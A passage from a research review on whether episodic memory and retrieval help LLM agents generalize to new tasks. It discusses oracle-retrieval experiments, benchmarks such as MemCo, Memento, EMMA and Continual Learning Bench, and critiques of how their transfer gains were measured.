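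Wang assumes without proof that ε(r) goes to zero as cases get closer. This means that any sufficiently close case must lead the model to a nearly optimal action, even if the case records a failure. The migrated database from the first section breaks this assumption if the agent matches situations by the wording of the question, because the old record is then at distance zero but leads to an outdated price. The results are also in some tension, since convergence with a changing store requires the store to stabilize, for example by having a fixed size, while near-optimal performance requires it to keep growing until it covers every situation.

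Wang describes ε(r) as a measure of the model's "radius of competence". A strong model might act well after reading a case quite far from the current problem, so it would need fewer cases. ε(r) thus represents generalization in the theory, and experiments have to measure how far a model generalizes.

### When stored examples are not enough

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, derive a limit on what retrieval can do when tasks combine known concepts in new ways. Suppose a field has k concepts and each task combines two of them. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. The store holds solved examples for n of them, and the agent answers those correctly. On every other pair, the model reads some stored examples and works out the answer with accuracy at most a. The agent's overall accuracy is then at most:

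n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If a = 0.40 and the store covers 95 pairs, accuracy is at most 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.70. To reach 0.90, the agent needs at least 159 stored pairs. With 40 concepts, it needs at least 650 of 780 pairs, so doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the number it must store.

All the improvement from 0.40 to 0.70 comes from pairs already in the store. On new pairs, accuracy never rises above 0.40, however many examples the agent collects. As in *Continual-ARC*, average accuracy could rise even if the agent doesn't generalize at all.

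Xu and colleagues compare this with a learner that updates its weights. If the combining rule belongs to a known class, the number of examples a suitable learner needs depends on the complexity of the class, not on the number of pairs. When the rule is simple and there are many concepts, the learner can need far fewer examples than there are pairs. But this learner is idealized, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the comparison on leading models with equal computation. Fine-tuning a real LLM on the same examples might not find the rule.

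This is compatible with Lampinen and colleagues, who describe failures of weights that are fixed by putting the information in context, because both arguments depend on what the model can do with material in its context. Models can reverse a relation they have just read, so retrieval helps there. But if a model can't work out how two unfamiliar clinical rules interact, even from several examples, retrieving more examples won't raise its accuracy on new combinations. Xu and colleagues note that their limit disappears if a already reaches the target accuracy.

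### Experiments with an oracle

Lampinen and colleagues tested their argument in four artificial worlds. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most LLMs) from random weights, so they knew everything in the training data.

One group of models had only their weights. The other also received past episodes, in both training and testing. For each problem, what the researchers call an oracle placed three to seven stored episodes in the context, at least one of which contained the needed information. In most of the worlds, the rest were random distractors. Both groups trained on the same kinds of experience, so the weights-only models had seen the needed information too.

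In the codebook world, each of 4,096 codes maps 40 input symbols to symbols from a set of 128. A training document names a code and then gives its definition, a message encoded with it, or both. For some codes, the researchers left certain symbols out of every encoded message, so the model saw their translations only in definitions. In the test, the model must encode a message that uses only those symbols, with no definition in the context.

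The weights-only model could recite the definition of such a code and could encode with those symbols when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it scored close to zero. The model with oracle retrieval did very well on the same test.

The reversal world has 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse. The models were trained on 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 reversed ones, then tested on the remaining 200 reversals. The weights-only model again scored close to zero, although it had trained on thousands of other reversals. Retrieval largely solved the problem.

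The results were weaker in a world of more natural text, where 11,000 documents describe 1,100 entities. The questions, each with 64 possible answers, test rephrased facts, reversals, two-step deductions, and facts about a category that the model can infer only from its parent category. When entities of the same kind shared many attributes, the weights-only model did fairly well by association. When the researchers chose questions and wrong answers that made association less useful, both models did worse and retrieval had a clearer, though still modest, advantage.

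Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the natural-text documents gave the model too little practice in using its context. They tested this in the two simpler worlds. One eighth of the reversal documents contained both a fact and its reverse, so the model could learn to infer one from the other in context. When they removed those documents, the model with oracle retrieval scored only about 12% on the held-out reversals. In the codebook world, the score without such documents was about 6%. These models still received the relevant episodes in training and testing, but they had not learned to use them well.

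LLMs get plenty of practice at using earlier text, because their pretraining data are full of documents that refer back to themselves, so the near-failures are less worrying for LLM agents in general. They still suggest that retrieving even a correct episode will do little to help when a task requires a kind of inference that the model has rarely practiced in context.

### Finding a new goal in a known maze

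The small world closest to an LLM agent's work is modeled on the rat experiments. An agent moves through a maze of rooms and sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Each maze contains 20 objects. The agent trains to walk to 15 of them, and the researchers hold out the other 5, which differ from maze to maze. The agent passes the held-out objects many times in training but never has one as its goal.

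Lampinen and colleagues built two versions of the maze task. In the first, agents learned from images by trial and error in 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms each. Some mazes came up much more often than others, and in each training episode the agent had to reach five goals in a row in the same maze. In the second, agents learned to imitate optimal routes through 100 mazes of 25 rooms each, drawn as text characters.

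Oracle retrieval raised success on the held-out objects in both versions. But even with retrieval, the agents were far from perfect on these objects and did much worse than on the ones they had trained to reach. The weights-only agents also found some held-out objects, because an agent can reach a goal by wandering around. Some experiments included controls with larger batches, longer sequences or irrelevant episodes, and these mostly failed to reproduce the benefits of retrieval.

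The researchers suggest that a maze is harder than a reversed fact because the agent has to turn what it recalls into a long sequence of correct moves. The trial-and-error version was also at a disadvantage because it stored each episode as the network's internal state, and the weights had changed by the time the network read that state back.

Training conditions mattered here too, because the agents needed varied practice in using a retrieved episode as well as access to the right one. Trial-and-error agents that had only one goal per episode failed on the held-out objects even with retrieval, since they never had a reason to use what they had seen earlier in the episode. Agents trained in 100 mazes instead of 3,072 also generalized poorly.

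### What the oracle hides

Lampinen and colleagues wrote the oracle's selection rule knowing which episodes were relevant. In the imitation version of the maze, the oracle retrieved only episodes that took place in the same maze and included the goal object. The researchers found that it also had to pick episodes that began at or near the agent's current position. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem has no such rule. The researchers say they deliberately set aside the problem of finding relevant episodes, and that it will limit what retrieval can achieve in practice.

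These small worlds probably make the search easier than it would be elsewhere. A codebook's name appears in both the problem and the relevant documents, so a simple text match would find them. The mazes are likewise identified by number. When an agent moves to a new kind of work, the useful episode may share only a method with the problem, not any names.

Surface similarities can mislead people too. Xu and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which physics novices grouped problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy. A search for similar wording would, like the novices, match an inclined-plane problem with other inclined-plane problems, even if solving them required different principles.

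Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested this on grammar, using an actual search instead of an oracle. A language model reads a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of a sentence, and should give the grammatical one a higher probability. Models do worse when the sentence contains rare words, even though the grammar is the same. Liu and Kim stored examples from the training text and retrieved the 16 nearest ones for each prediction. The final prediction weighted what followed in those examples at 25% and the model's own output at 75%. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, the larger of their two models. Guessing would score 0.50.

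| Grammar tested | Common words, model alone | Common words, with retrieval | Rare words, model alone | Rare words, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Wh-questions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Relative clauses | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Retrieval helped most where the model was weakest, as the theory of complementary learning systems would predict. For relative clauses, it cut the gap between common and rare words from 48 points to 25, but some gap remained in every test.

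Liu and Kim then varied what the search matched. When it matched only the meanings of words, retrieval mostly had no effect or made results worse. Matching grammatical structure mattered much more. Randomly chosen examples that included matching structures did at least as well as the most similar examples without them. This is indirect evidence about agents, because the rare words had still appeared in the model's training data and the method mixes predictions instead of placing episodes in the context. It does show that a search by meaning can miss the examples that would help.

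### An agent that searches its own memory

*Agentic Episodic Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that has to retrieve episodes itself. It plays BabyAI-Text, a set of grid games in which text describes what is ahead of the agent, and the agent has to reach an object, pick one up, or unlock a door. It retrieves episodes using an LLM and an off-the-shelf text encoder, without training either one further.

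At each step, an LLM first writes a short summary of the scene, such as "target left and forward", with notes on nearby obstacles and whether the agent is carrying anything. Given a second prompt, an LLM then decides whether to use memory. If so, the agent finds the stored summary most similar to the current one and repeats the action that earned the highest return there. Otherwise, an LLM chooses the action using a map of the rooms visited so far.

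After 70,000 steps of play, Yang and colleagues tested the agent on layouts with familiar objects and on layouts with objects and colors it had never seen. The table compares its success rates with those of GLAM, an LLM that was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and has no episodic memory.

| Game | Agentic Episodic Control, familiar objects | Agentic Episodic Control, new objects | GLAM, familiar objects | GLAM, new objects |
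|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Pick up an object among distractors | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Unlock a door | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Find an object across six rooms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The agent with memory performed almost as well when the objects changed, largely because its summaries replace the object's name with the word "target". A new object therefore produces the same summary as an old one, and the problem is already familiar when the agent searches its memory. The LLM does this generalizing when it writes the summary, following a prompt that the designers wrote for these games. GLAM's performance also dropped little, which suggests that new object names are a mild change for any agent built on an LLM.

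Yang and colleagues also gave the agent episodes from a different game. It succeeded at going to an object 75% of the time with episodes from the game of picking up an object by its location, compared with 83% with episodes from the same game. When the two games were swapped, it succeeded 39% of the time with episodes from the other game and 52% with episodes from the same game. Most of the benefit seems to carry over, probably because both games involve walking up to a target.

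But the experiment has no reset run. Its baseline agent also has a memory from the same game, but it stores raw scene descriptions instead of summaries. That agent scored 49% and 30%, which shows the value of the summaries but not whether having any episodes helps. A reset run would also be hard to interpret, because with an empty store the agent moves at random whenever it decides to consult its memory. ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, two methods that prompt the same LLM to reason before acting, scored 35% and 36% at going to an object. They lacked the summaries and the map as well as the memory, so the difference can't be attributed to the episodes alone.

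Yang and colleagues did isolate one decision about memory, when to consult it, by letting the agent consult the same stored episodes at every step instead of only at selected moments. Its success rate fell in all three games, most of all in the one about unlocking a door. This matches the formula's case of a distant problem, where acting on a poor match is worse than ignoring the store. The prompt that selects the moments serves the same purpose as Wang's void case, but it only checks whether the summary gives a direction to the target. In a grid game, that is a good sign that memory will help, but it has no obvious counterpart in most other work.

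## Tests that fill the memory on one set of tasks and use it on another

An experimenter can test whether experience carries over to other tasks by letting an agent collect episodes on one set of tasks, A, freezing the memory store, and testing the agent on another set, B. The gain is the agent's score on B minus its score in a reset run, where it attempts B with an empty store. Because the store is frozen, any gain has to come from the episodes collected on A.

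The gain is easier to interpret with a third score, measured after filling the store with episodes from other tasks of B's kind. Suppose an agent solves 20% of B with an empty store, 30% with episodes from A, and 70% with episodes of B's kind. Episodes of B's kind add 50 points and episodes from A add 10, so a fifth of the benefit carries over. Few studies report all three scores, and without the third, readers can't tell whether those 10 points are most of what memory could add or very little of it.

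### The same chores in new rooms

In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a memory that several agents share. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, each of four agents does 100 chores in one kind of room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom). Each agent keeps a local memory of its own rooms, including what it tried and what failed. The harness also rewrites some of the agent's lessons in general terms, so that "soap" becomes "target object" and "basin" becomes "water source". A general lesson is added to a global memory, which all four agents can read, once enough episodes support it. Two are enough if no episode contradicts the lesson.

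The researchers then freeze both memories and have every agent attempt chores in all four kinds of room. They call a room unseen if the agent being tested has never worked in one like it. But another agent has, and its experience is in the global memory, which therefore covers every kind of room in the test. The benchmark's held-out layouts rearrange the rooms but keep the same six types of chore. Most of these tests are on the second rung of the ladder of distance, a new instance of a known task.

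The table gives the percentage of chores solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Familiar layouts, no memory | Familiar layouts, MemCo | Held-out layouts, no memory | Held-out layouts, MemCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 84.2 | 46.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 | 96.6 | 79.7 | 97.5 |

The gains are large, and for all three models they are at least as large on new layouts as on familiar ones. But much of the benefit depends on the limit of 30 steps per chore. When Liao and colleagues allowed 50 steps, Qwen3-32B solved 95.7% of the chores in held-out layouts without memory and 100% with MemCo, so the gain fell from 18 points to 4. The model could already do nearly all of these chores, and memory mainly reduced how much it had to search.

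One comparison comes closer to testing an agent beyond its stored experience. An agent using Qwen3-32B, with only its local memory of one kind of room, completed 89.6% of chores in held-out layouts across all four kinds of room, about 10 points more than with no memory. Some of those chores were in the kind of room the memory covered, so the gain in the other three could be smaller. The agent completed 97.1% with only the global memory and 97.9% with both.

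These results also depended on leaving most of the memory out of the prompt. Before each action, the harness discards records that conflict with the current situation or call for an unavailable action, and passes on fewer than two records on average. When the researchers inserted three local and three global records at every step instead, success in held-out layouts fell to 79.3%, no better than with an empty store. Ranking the records by relevance mattered much less, since success was still 97.1% with every relevance score set to zero. For these chores, filtering out records that don't apply seems to matter more than finding the best ones.

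Gains were smaller on a set of symbolic planning problems, where the agents practiced and were tested in the same four domains. MemCo raised scores by less than 3 points with Qwen3-32B and lowered them by about 2 with GPT-4o-mini.

### Questions from other collections

Memento, the web-research agent that Zhou and colleagues built on their formula for stored cases, splits its work between two models. A planner, GPT-4.1, divides a question into subtasks. An executor, o4-mini, carries them out with a search engine, a web crawler, a code interpreter, and tools for reading files. The planner reads the results and either revises the plan or gives an answer. The harness then saves the question, the final plan, and whether the answer was correct as one case. The case leaves out the executor's searches and the pages the executor read, so it contains much less than a full episode.

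When a new question arrives, the harness retrieves several cases and adds them to the planner's prompt, but not the executor's. In the simpler version, the harness picks the cases whose questions are most similar to the new one. In the other version, a small neural network reads the new question and a stored case, and estimates the probability that a plan made with that case will lead to a correct answer. The harness then picks the cases with the highest estimates. Training on the agent's own successes and failures changes this network's weights, while the weights of both language models stay fixed.

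To test generalization, the researchers filled the store using four question sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA) and tested the agent on three others (MusiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA). The agent retrieved four stored cases for each question. The reported gains of 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points come from this test.

Zhou and colleagues call the three test collections out-of-distribution because their questions differ in style and subject. But all seven collections consist of factual questions with short answers, and the agent uses the same tools for all of them. Like HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, MusiQue and Bamboogle contain questions that require chaining several facts together. PopQA has questions about single facts on people, places and works, as does much of TriviaQA. MusiQue also includes questions made by joining simpler ones from existing collections, including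 Natural Questions. The test is therefore on the third rung at most, a new task of a known family, and many of its questions are closer to the second. It shows that plans for some factual questions help with others, but it doesn't involve a new kind of work.

The stored cases may also help mainly by showing the planner what a good plan looks like, which almost any successful case could do. In another experiment, on all seven collections, the researchers varied the number of retrieved cases. The average score was 72.2% with none, 77.9% with one, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32. A single case provided most of the benefit, which is consistent with this explanation. A run with randomly chosen cases would help to separate it from the reuse of relevant experience, but the researchers report none.

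Zhou and colleagues also had the agent go through the questions five times while its store grew. With learned retrieval, its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4%, which they present as evidence of continual learning. But the agent without memory improved almost as much, from 78.7% to 84.5%, so the stored cases didn't cause most of the improvement. The advantage of memory shrank from 1.8 points on the first pass to 1.0 on the last, and with the simpler retrieval it ended at 0.4. In their main comparison on the same collections, memory added 8.2 points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how they measured it.

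The reported gains have other weaknesses. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so a gain of 9.6 points means 12 more correct answers. The researchers also found signs that the models' training data included material from these collections. OpenAI has since replaced both models with much stronger ones, which may plan well enough without an example.

Memento's best-known result comes from GAIA, a set of harder questions that can take dozens of steps with several tools. The agent filled its memory on the validation questions and then, with a stronger executor, scored 79.4% on the test questions. There is no matching test score with an empty memory, so it is unknown how much the memory helped.

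### Chores of a different kind

A harder test is whether an agent with stored experience of one kind of chore can do another. Ferraz and colleagues divided ALFWorld's six types of chore into an easy group and a hard group. The easy chores are placing an object somewhere, cleaning and placing an object, and examining an object under a lamp. The hard ones are heating and placing an object, cooling and placing an object, and placing two objects. They also divided ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science experiments, into easy and hard tasks. The easy tasks include melting substances and finding animals, and the hard ones include growing fruit, mixing paints and testing whether materials conduct electricity.

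A scripted expert supplied the episodes, so the agents didn't collect their own. The store included failed episodes as well as successful ones, and the harness retrieved two at the start of each task by comparing task descriptions. The researchers tested four small open models in four arrangements:

- The model keeps its original weights and receives retrieved episodes.
- The researchers fine-tune the model on successful easy episodes, and it receives no episodes at test time.
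- They fine-tune it in the same way, but it does receive episodes at test time.
- They fine-tune it with retrieved episodes already in its context, so that it can learn to use them, and it also receives episodes at test time.

The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The table gives success rates on hard tasks only. In each cell, the first number is for ALFWorld and the second for ScienceWorld.

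| Model | Original weights, with episodes | Fine-tuned, no episodes | Fine-tuned, episodes at test only | Fine-tuned with episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 / 18.8 | 34.4 / 15.6 | 67.2 / 28.1 | 88.5 / 42.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 / 6.3 | 1.6 / 6.3 | 3.3 / 7.8 | 73.8 / 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 / 6.2 | 21.3 / 7.8 | 70.5 / 23.4 | 90.2 / 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 / 15.6 | 23.0 / 14.1 | 68.9 / 12.5 | 91.8 / 29.7 |

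After ordinary fine-tuning, Ministral solved 98.6% of the easy chores in ALFWorld but only 34.4% of the hard ones. With retrieved episodes in both training and testing, it solved 97.3% of the easy chores and 88.5% of the hard ones. All four models improved on the hard tasks in ALFWorld, and all but Gemma did in ScienceWorld.

These numbers seem to show that an agent can do types of chore its model never trained on when its memory holds episodes of the same types. In the hard tasks, an agent that had to heat an egg could read how the expert had heated something else.

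The next table shows Ministral's reported success rate on hard tasks with different memory stores. The rates are averaged over three runs, so the last row differs slightly from the table above.

| Episodes in the store | Original weights, ALFWorld | Original weights, ScienceWorld | Fine-tuned with episodes, ALFWorld | Fine-tuned with episodes, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 4.7 | 30.6 | 3.1 |
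| Easy tasks only | 8.7 | 15.6 | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| Five of each type of hard task | 36.1 | 22.9 | 83.6 | 54.7 |
| All hard-task episodes | 44.3 | 20.3 | 91.8 | 47.9 |

The second row is the test of transfer to a different kind of task. In ALFWorld, easy episodes added 8.7 points for the model with its original weights, while hard episodes added 44.3, so about a fifth of the benefit carried over. For the model fine-tuned with episodes, about a fifth carried over in ALFWorld (10.9 points of 61.2) and about a seventh in ScienceWorld (6.3 of 44.8). The model that had practiced without episodes gained nothing from easy episodes, scoring 29.5% on the hard chores in ALFWorld with them and 31.1% without.

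With its original weights, Ministral did get 10.9 of the available 15.6 points from easy episodes in ScienceWorld, but even the right episodes helped it little there. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that unrelated episodes can still show a model how to format its actions and break a task into steps. This is plausible because the prompt gave the model only a list of action templates, and without episodes it solved only 8% of the easy chores in ALFWorld. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how to operate the simulation. A stronger model that could already operate it would gain less from such episodes.

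In the third row, the model fine-tuned with episodes reached 83.6% in ALFWorld with only fifteen stored episodes, five for each type of hard chore. The full store of 1,805 added only 8 points. In ScienceWorld, the small store did slightly better than the full one. An agent in a new environment may therefore need only a handful of relevant examples, but a large store of episodes from other tasks is a poor substitute for them.

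Fine-tuning on the easy episodes also produced some transfer. Ministral started at 0% on the hard chores in ALFWorld. Retrieving easy episodes raised it to 8.7%, and ordinary fine-tuning on successful easy episodes raised it to 31.1%. Fine-tuning therefore helped more than retrieval there, although Ferraz and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as collapsing on hard tasks. In ScienceWorld the two methods were about equal, at 14.6% and 15.6%.

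Transfer between two sets of tasks can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other, even though the distance between them is the same. In the experiments with original weights, hard episodes raised Ministral's success on easy ALFWorld chores from 8.2% to 39.7%, close to the 47.3% it reached with easy episodes. Easy episodes raised its success on hard chores only from 0% to 11.5%, compared with 47.0% for hard episodes. These runs used slightly different retrieval settings from the table above. One likely reason for the difference is that an episode of heating an apple and putting it away also covers picking up and placing an object, while an episode of only placing an apple doesn't cover heating. ScienceWorld did not show the same pattern.

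### New applications and subjects

*EMMA* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on software they have not practiced with. It uses AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications that an agent operates by writing code. The agent learns from 90 training tasks and then takes two tests, one of 168 ordinary tasks and one of 417 "challenge" tasks that each need at least one application absent from training. The challenge tasks fall between the third and fourth rungs because they introduce new applications but keep the same simulated world and way of working in it.

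EMMA stores lessons from past episodes rather than the episodes themselves, although it calls its memory episodic. A controller divides each task among several sub-agents. When the system fails a training task, the model reviews the whole attempt, identifies the step that went wrong, and makes one change. Depending on the type of failure, it may edit a sub-agent's instructions, write a procedure for a class of problems, create a new sub-agent, or add a note about how to divide up the work. The harness rejects any change that contains the task's answer or copies a long passage from its text. The system then tries the task again, up to six times in all. After one pass through the training tasks, the memory is frozen.

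Averaged over five models, EMMA solved 84.2% of the ordinary tasks and 73.8% of the challenge tasks. Niu and colleagues compared it with four other systems that learn from the same training tasks. EMMA learned better than these alternatives, but the main results include no run without learning, so they don't measure how much its memory helps with an unfamiliar application. The strongest alternative on average, ACE, builds a list of lessons for a single agent and scored 72.3% and 67.4%. EMMA's lead fell from 11.9 points on ordinary tasks to 6.4 on challenge tasks. Some of its advantage may depend on the applications it practiced with, although the challenge tasks could also be harder for other reasons.

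The choice of learning system mattered much less for the strongest model, Claude Opus 5. With it, all five systems scored between 84.4% and 89.2% on the challenge tasks, compared with 0.5% to 62.6% with DeepSeek v3.2. The systems learned very different things, so their similar scores with Opus 5 suggest that the performance came mostly from the model itself. Some of the systems may have made DeepSeek worse, so its wide range of scores doesn't show that a weaker model gains more from memory.

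A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring the gain. KramaBench contains data-analysis tasks from six scientific fields, and EMMA learned from 28 of them before being tested on another 76 from the same fields. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy was 50.6% when the system could learn only notes on dividing up the work, 59.1% when it could also learn procedures, and 64.7% when it could create new sub-agents as well. Procedures and sub-agents together therefore added 14 percentage points on new tasks from familiar fields. Every version had the notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped.

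In one example from a set of reasoning puzzles, EMMA failed a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, then wrote a general method for encoding the clues as constraints and created a sub-agent to apply it. It solved the next three puzzles of this type on the first attempt, and later solved one with 52 clues from the test set. The training set included examples from all 23 categories of puzzle in the test set, so EMMA was reusing a method on a new instance of a known task.

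In *CLIN* (2023), Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had an agent write down causal rules, such as one action being necessary for another, after each attempt at a ScienceWorld task. Carrying those rules over raised its first-attempt score by 4 points out of 100 in new environments and 13 on new tasks. Further attempts, with the memory still updating, added another 17 and 7 points respectively. Only the first-attempt gains measure what earlier experience contributed, because the later gains include practice on the test task itself.

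*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to web browsing and software repair. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded, then writes short strategies from both successes and failures. The harness retrieves the most relevant ones for later tasks. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, this raised success by 4.6 to 8.3 points over an agent without memory, depending on the model. On Mind2Web, which has separate tests for new tasks, new websites and new domains, the gains were especially clear in new domains. But the agent keeps adding strategies during these tests, so it may already have stored experience from the new domain when it reaches a later task. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate transfer from other domains as a test with a frozen store would.

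*Agent Hospital* (Junkai Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether experience treating simulated patients helps on a written medical exam. Language models play the patients, nurses and doctors in a simulated hospital, and the doctor agents save successful cases and draw lessons from their mistakes. After treating about ten thousand patients, a doctor agent correctly answered 93.06% of the questions on respiratory diseases in a subset of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The experience seems to have helped with the exam. However, a language model helped to generate the patients, so the doctor agent may have gained that model's medical knowledge from the stored cases, along with any clinical experience. The exam score also doesn't show that the agent would treat real patients better.

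### Stores that agents fill themselves

An experimenter who fills a store in advance can choose what goes into it. Working agents have less control because they meet many kinds of tasks and often fail. Ferraz and colleagues tested both problems.

Mixing different tasks in one store did little harm when the harness searched it only once, at the start of each chore. With two retrieved episodes and its original weights, Ministral solved 48.1% of the hard chores in ALFWorld using a store of easy and hard episodes, and 47.0% using hard episodes alone. The task description was apparently enough to find relevant episodes. But when the harness retrieved four episodes and repeated the search at every step, the success rate was 55.7% with the mixed store and 65.6% with hard episodes alone. The researchers suggest that constantly replacing the examples can confuse the model, because its past actions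 stay in the context after the episodes that prompted them are removed.

An agent's own failures were a bigger problem. Without episodes, Ministral with its original weights failed all 61 hard chores in ALFWorld, so an agent built on it would have started with a store full of failures. Ferraz and colleagues saved these attempts, labeled them as failures, and let the agent try the same chores again. With its original weights, it still solved none. The version fine-tuned with episodes solved 60.7%, about twice its score with an empty store. The agent was retrying the same problems, so this did not test transfer to new ones, but it shows that a model can learn to use failures. In ScienceWorld, the same version solved only 4.7% with failed attempts and 3.1% without.

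Failures can also displace better episodes. When the researchers added the failed attempts to the full store of expert episodes on hard chores, success fell from 44.3% to 34.4% in ALFWorld with the original weights, and from 47.9% to 29.7% in ScienceWorld with the version fine-tuned with episodes. The harness retrieves only two episodes, and an agent's earlier attempt at the same task is likely to be the closest match to its description, so the harness can retrieve a failure instead of an expert's solution.

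## Tests on a sequence of related tasks

The transfer tests above fill the agent's memory and freeze it before the test begins. In a sequence test, the agent works through a series of tasks and updates its memory after each one, so each task tests what the agent has stored from earlier ones. The tasks share some structure that the agent isn't told about, such as the layout of a database or the habits of an opponent. An agent that works out this structure early can use it on later tasks.

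Testing agents on a sequence of related tasks is closer to how people use them. But, as with the invented puzzle agent, a large average gain can come entirely from kinds of tasks the agent has already seen. The results show whether stored experience helps on new kinds of problems only if the sequence includes such problems and their scores are reported separately.

Early benchmarks of this type include StreamBench (2024) and LifelongAgentBench (2025). StreamBench gave agents a stream of questions with feedback on each answer. LifelongAgentBench arranged tasks so that later ones reuse named skills, such as particular database commands, from earlier ones. Evo-Memory (2025) turned existing test collections into streams and compared memory systems on them. Asawa and colleagues object to building streams from ordinary test collections, because the questions in them are meant to be varied and independent.

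### Continual Learning Bench

For *Continual Learning Bench*, released in June 2026, Asawa and colleagues accepted a task only if it met three conditions. Agents have to start well below the maximum score, for lack of knowledge that general training can't supply. The instances have to share a structure that an agent can discover, and work on early instances has to produce feedback that helps with later ones. Two of the researchers checked each task, and two or three experts in the field then judged whether it was realistic and whether memory should help. Six tasks passed, with 301 instances in all:

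- Database questions (40 instances), the task with the disguised Amazon reviews.
- Radio monitoring (90 scans). The agent reports which parts of a radio band are occupied, but each scan shows only the transmitters active at that moment, and some stay silent for long periods.
- Sales forecasts (12 years). The agent sees one year of sales from one of a furniture retailer's three stores and forecasts demand at all three.
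- Software repairs (19 issues from two Python projects). A repair scores more if the agent finishes it in fewer steps.
- Poker (120 hands) against three types of opponent with fixed strategies, two of which return later.
- Patient survival (20 datasets from five studies of an invented disease). Each study records different variables, and the agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients, including some that the current study can't observe.

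Several tasks also check whether an agent can give up what it has learned. The database migration after question 20 adds a column of new Electronics prices, splits the dates of the musical-instrument reviews into year and month, and deletes 30% of the original timestamps. It also adds a column for verified purchases of office products but fills in only 70% of the rows, so an agent can't simply trust the newest data.

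Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory, nearly all of them five times per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4% of the possible improvement, with the simplest arrangement, which keeps the whole history in the context. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it rewrote as it worked. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the whole history but only 8.6% with ACE, the system that builds a list of lessons. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems, but GPT-5.4's average gain was about the same, 20.2%, with Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant.

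The table shows the gain on each task, calculated from the published rewards, as a percentage of the possible improvement.

| Task | Sonnet 4.6, whole history | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, whole history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71 | 75 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Database questions | 25 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 23 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
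| Software repairs | 23 | 8 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Patient survival | 7 | 16 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 25.4 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |

Nearly half of Sonnet's average gain with the whole history comes from the sales forecasts. In that task, an agent with memory can pool several years of data from all three stores, while an agent that is reset has data from only one store and one year. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more data. Radio monitoring is similar, because the agent mainly has to remember transmitters it has already seen.

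Poker accounts for 4.6 of the 7.2 points by which the notepad trails the whole history. Over 120 hands, Sonnet won 317 big blinds in its reset run and 115 with its notes.

In the transcripts, agents misused their experience in two ways. In the sales task, one agent decided it had forecast too many king-size beds for New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next round it decided it had forecast too few, and predicted growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. It let the latest result override the long-run trend it had seen. In the survival task, an agent reached its fifteenth dataset with notes from earlier studies, which had measured variables that this one lacked. It dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study and submitted the same average for all of them.

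Stability, the gain on the first instance after conditions change, is the most relevant figure for generalization. ACE and GPT-5.4 with the whole history had almost no gain on these instances. Sonnet's notepad had the largest, although its total gain was smaller than that of the whole history. These first instances come from the same environment, so even a large gain on them would not show that the agent can handle a new kind of work.

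All these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. The public leaderboard still listed only 12 systems in July 2026, though Anthropic has since run the benchmark on its own models.

### When the tasks change partway

In *Continual Learning Bench*, the rules of an environment change but the environment itself stays. Chen and colleagues went further and changed the kind of task as well. Nothing tells the agent when a new block of 50 tasks begins. They tested four kinds of change, which they call drift:

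- Topic drift: the agent answers questions about three databases in turn.
- Workflow drift: the tools stay the same but the right behavior reverses. In the first block, users leave out necessary details and the agent should ask for them. In the second, users supply everything and asking counts against the agent.
- Domain drift: the agent moves from science experiments in ScienceWorld to operating software tools, and then to a database.
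- Compound drift: the agent works on two databases and then on both kinds of tool request.

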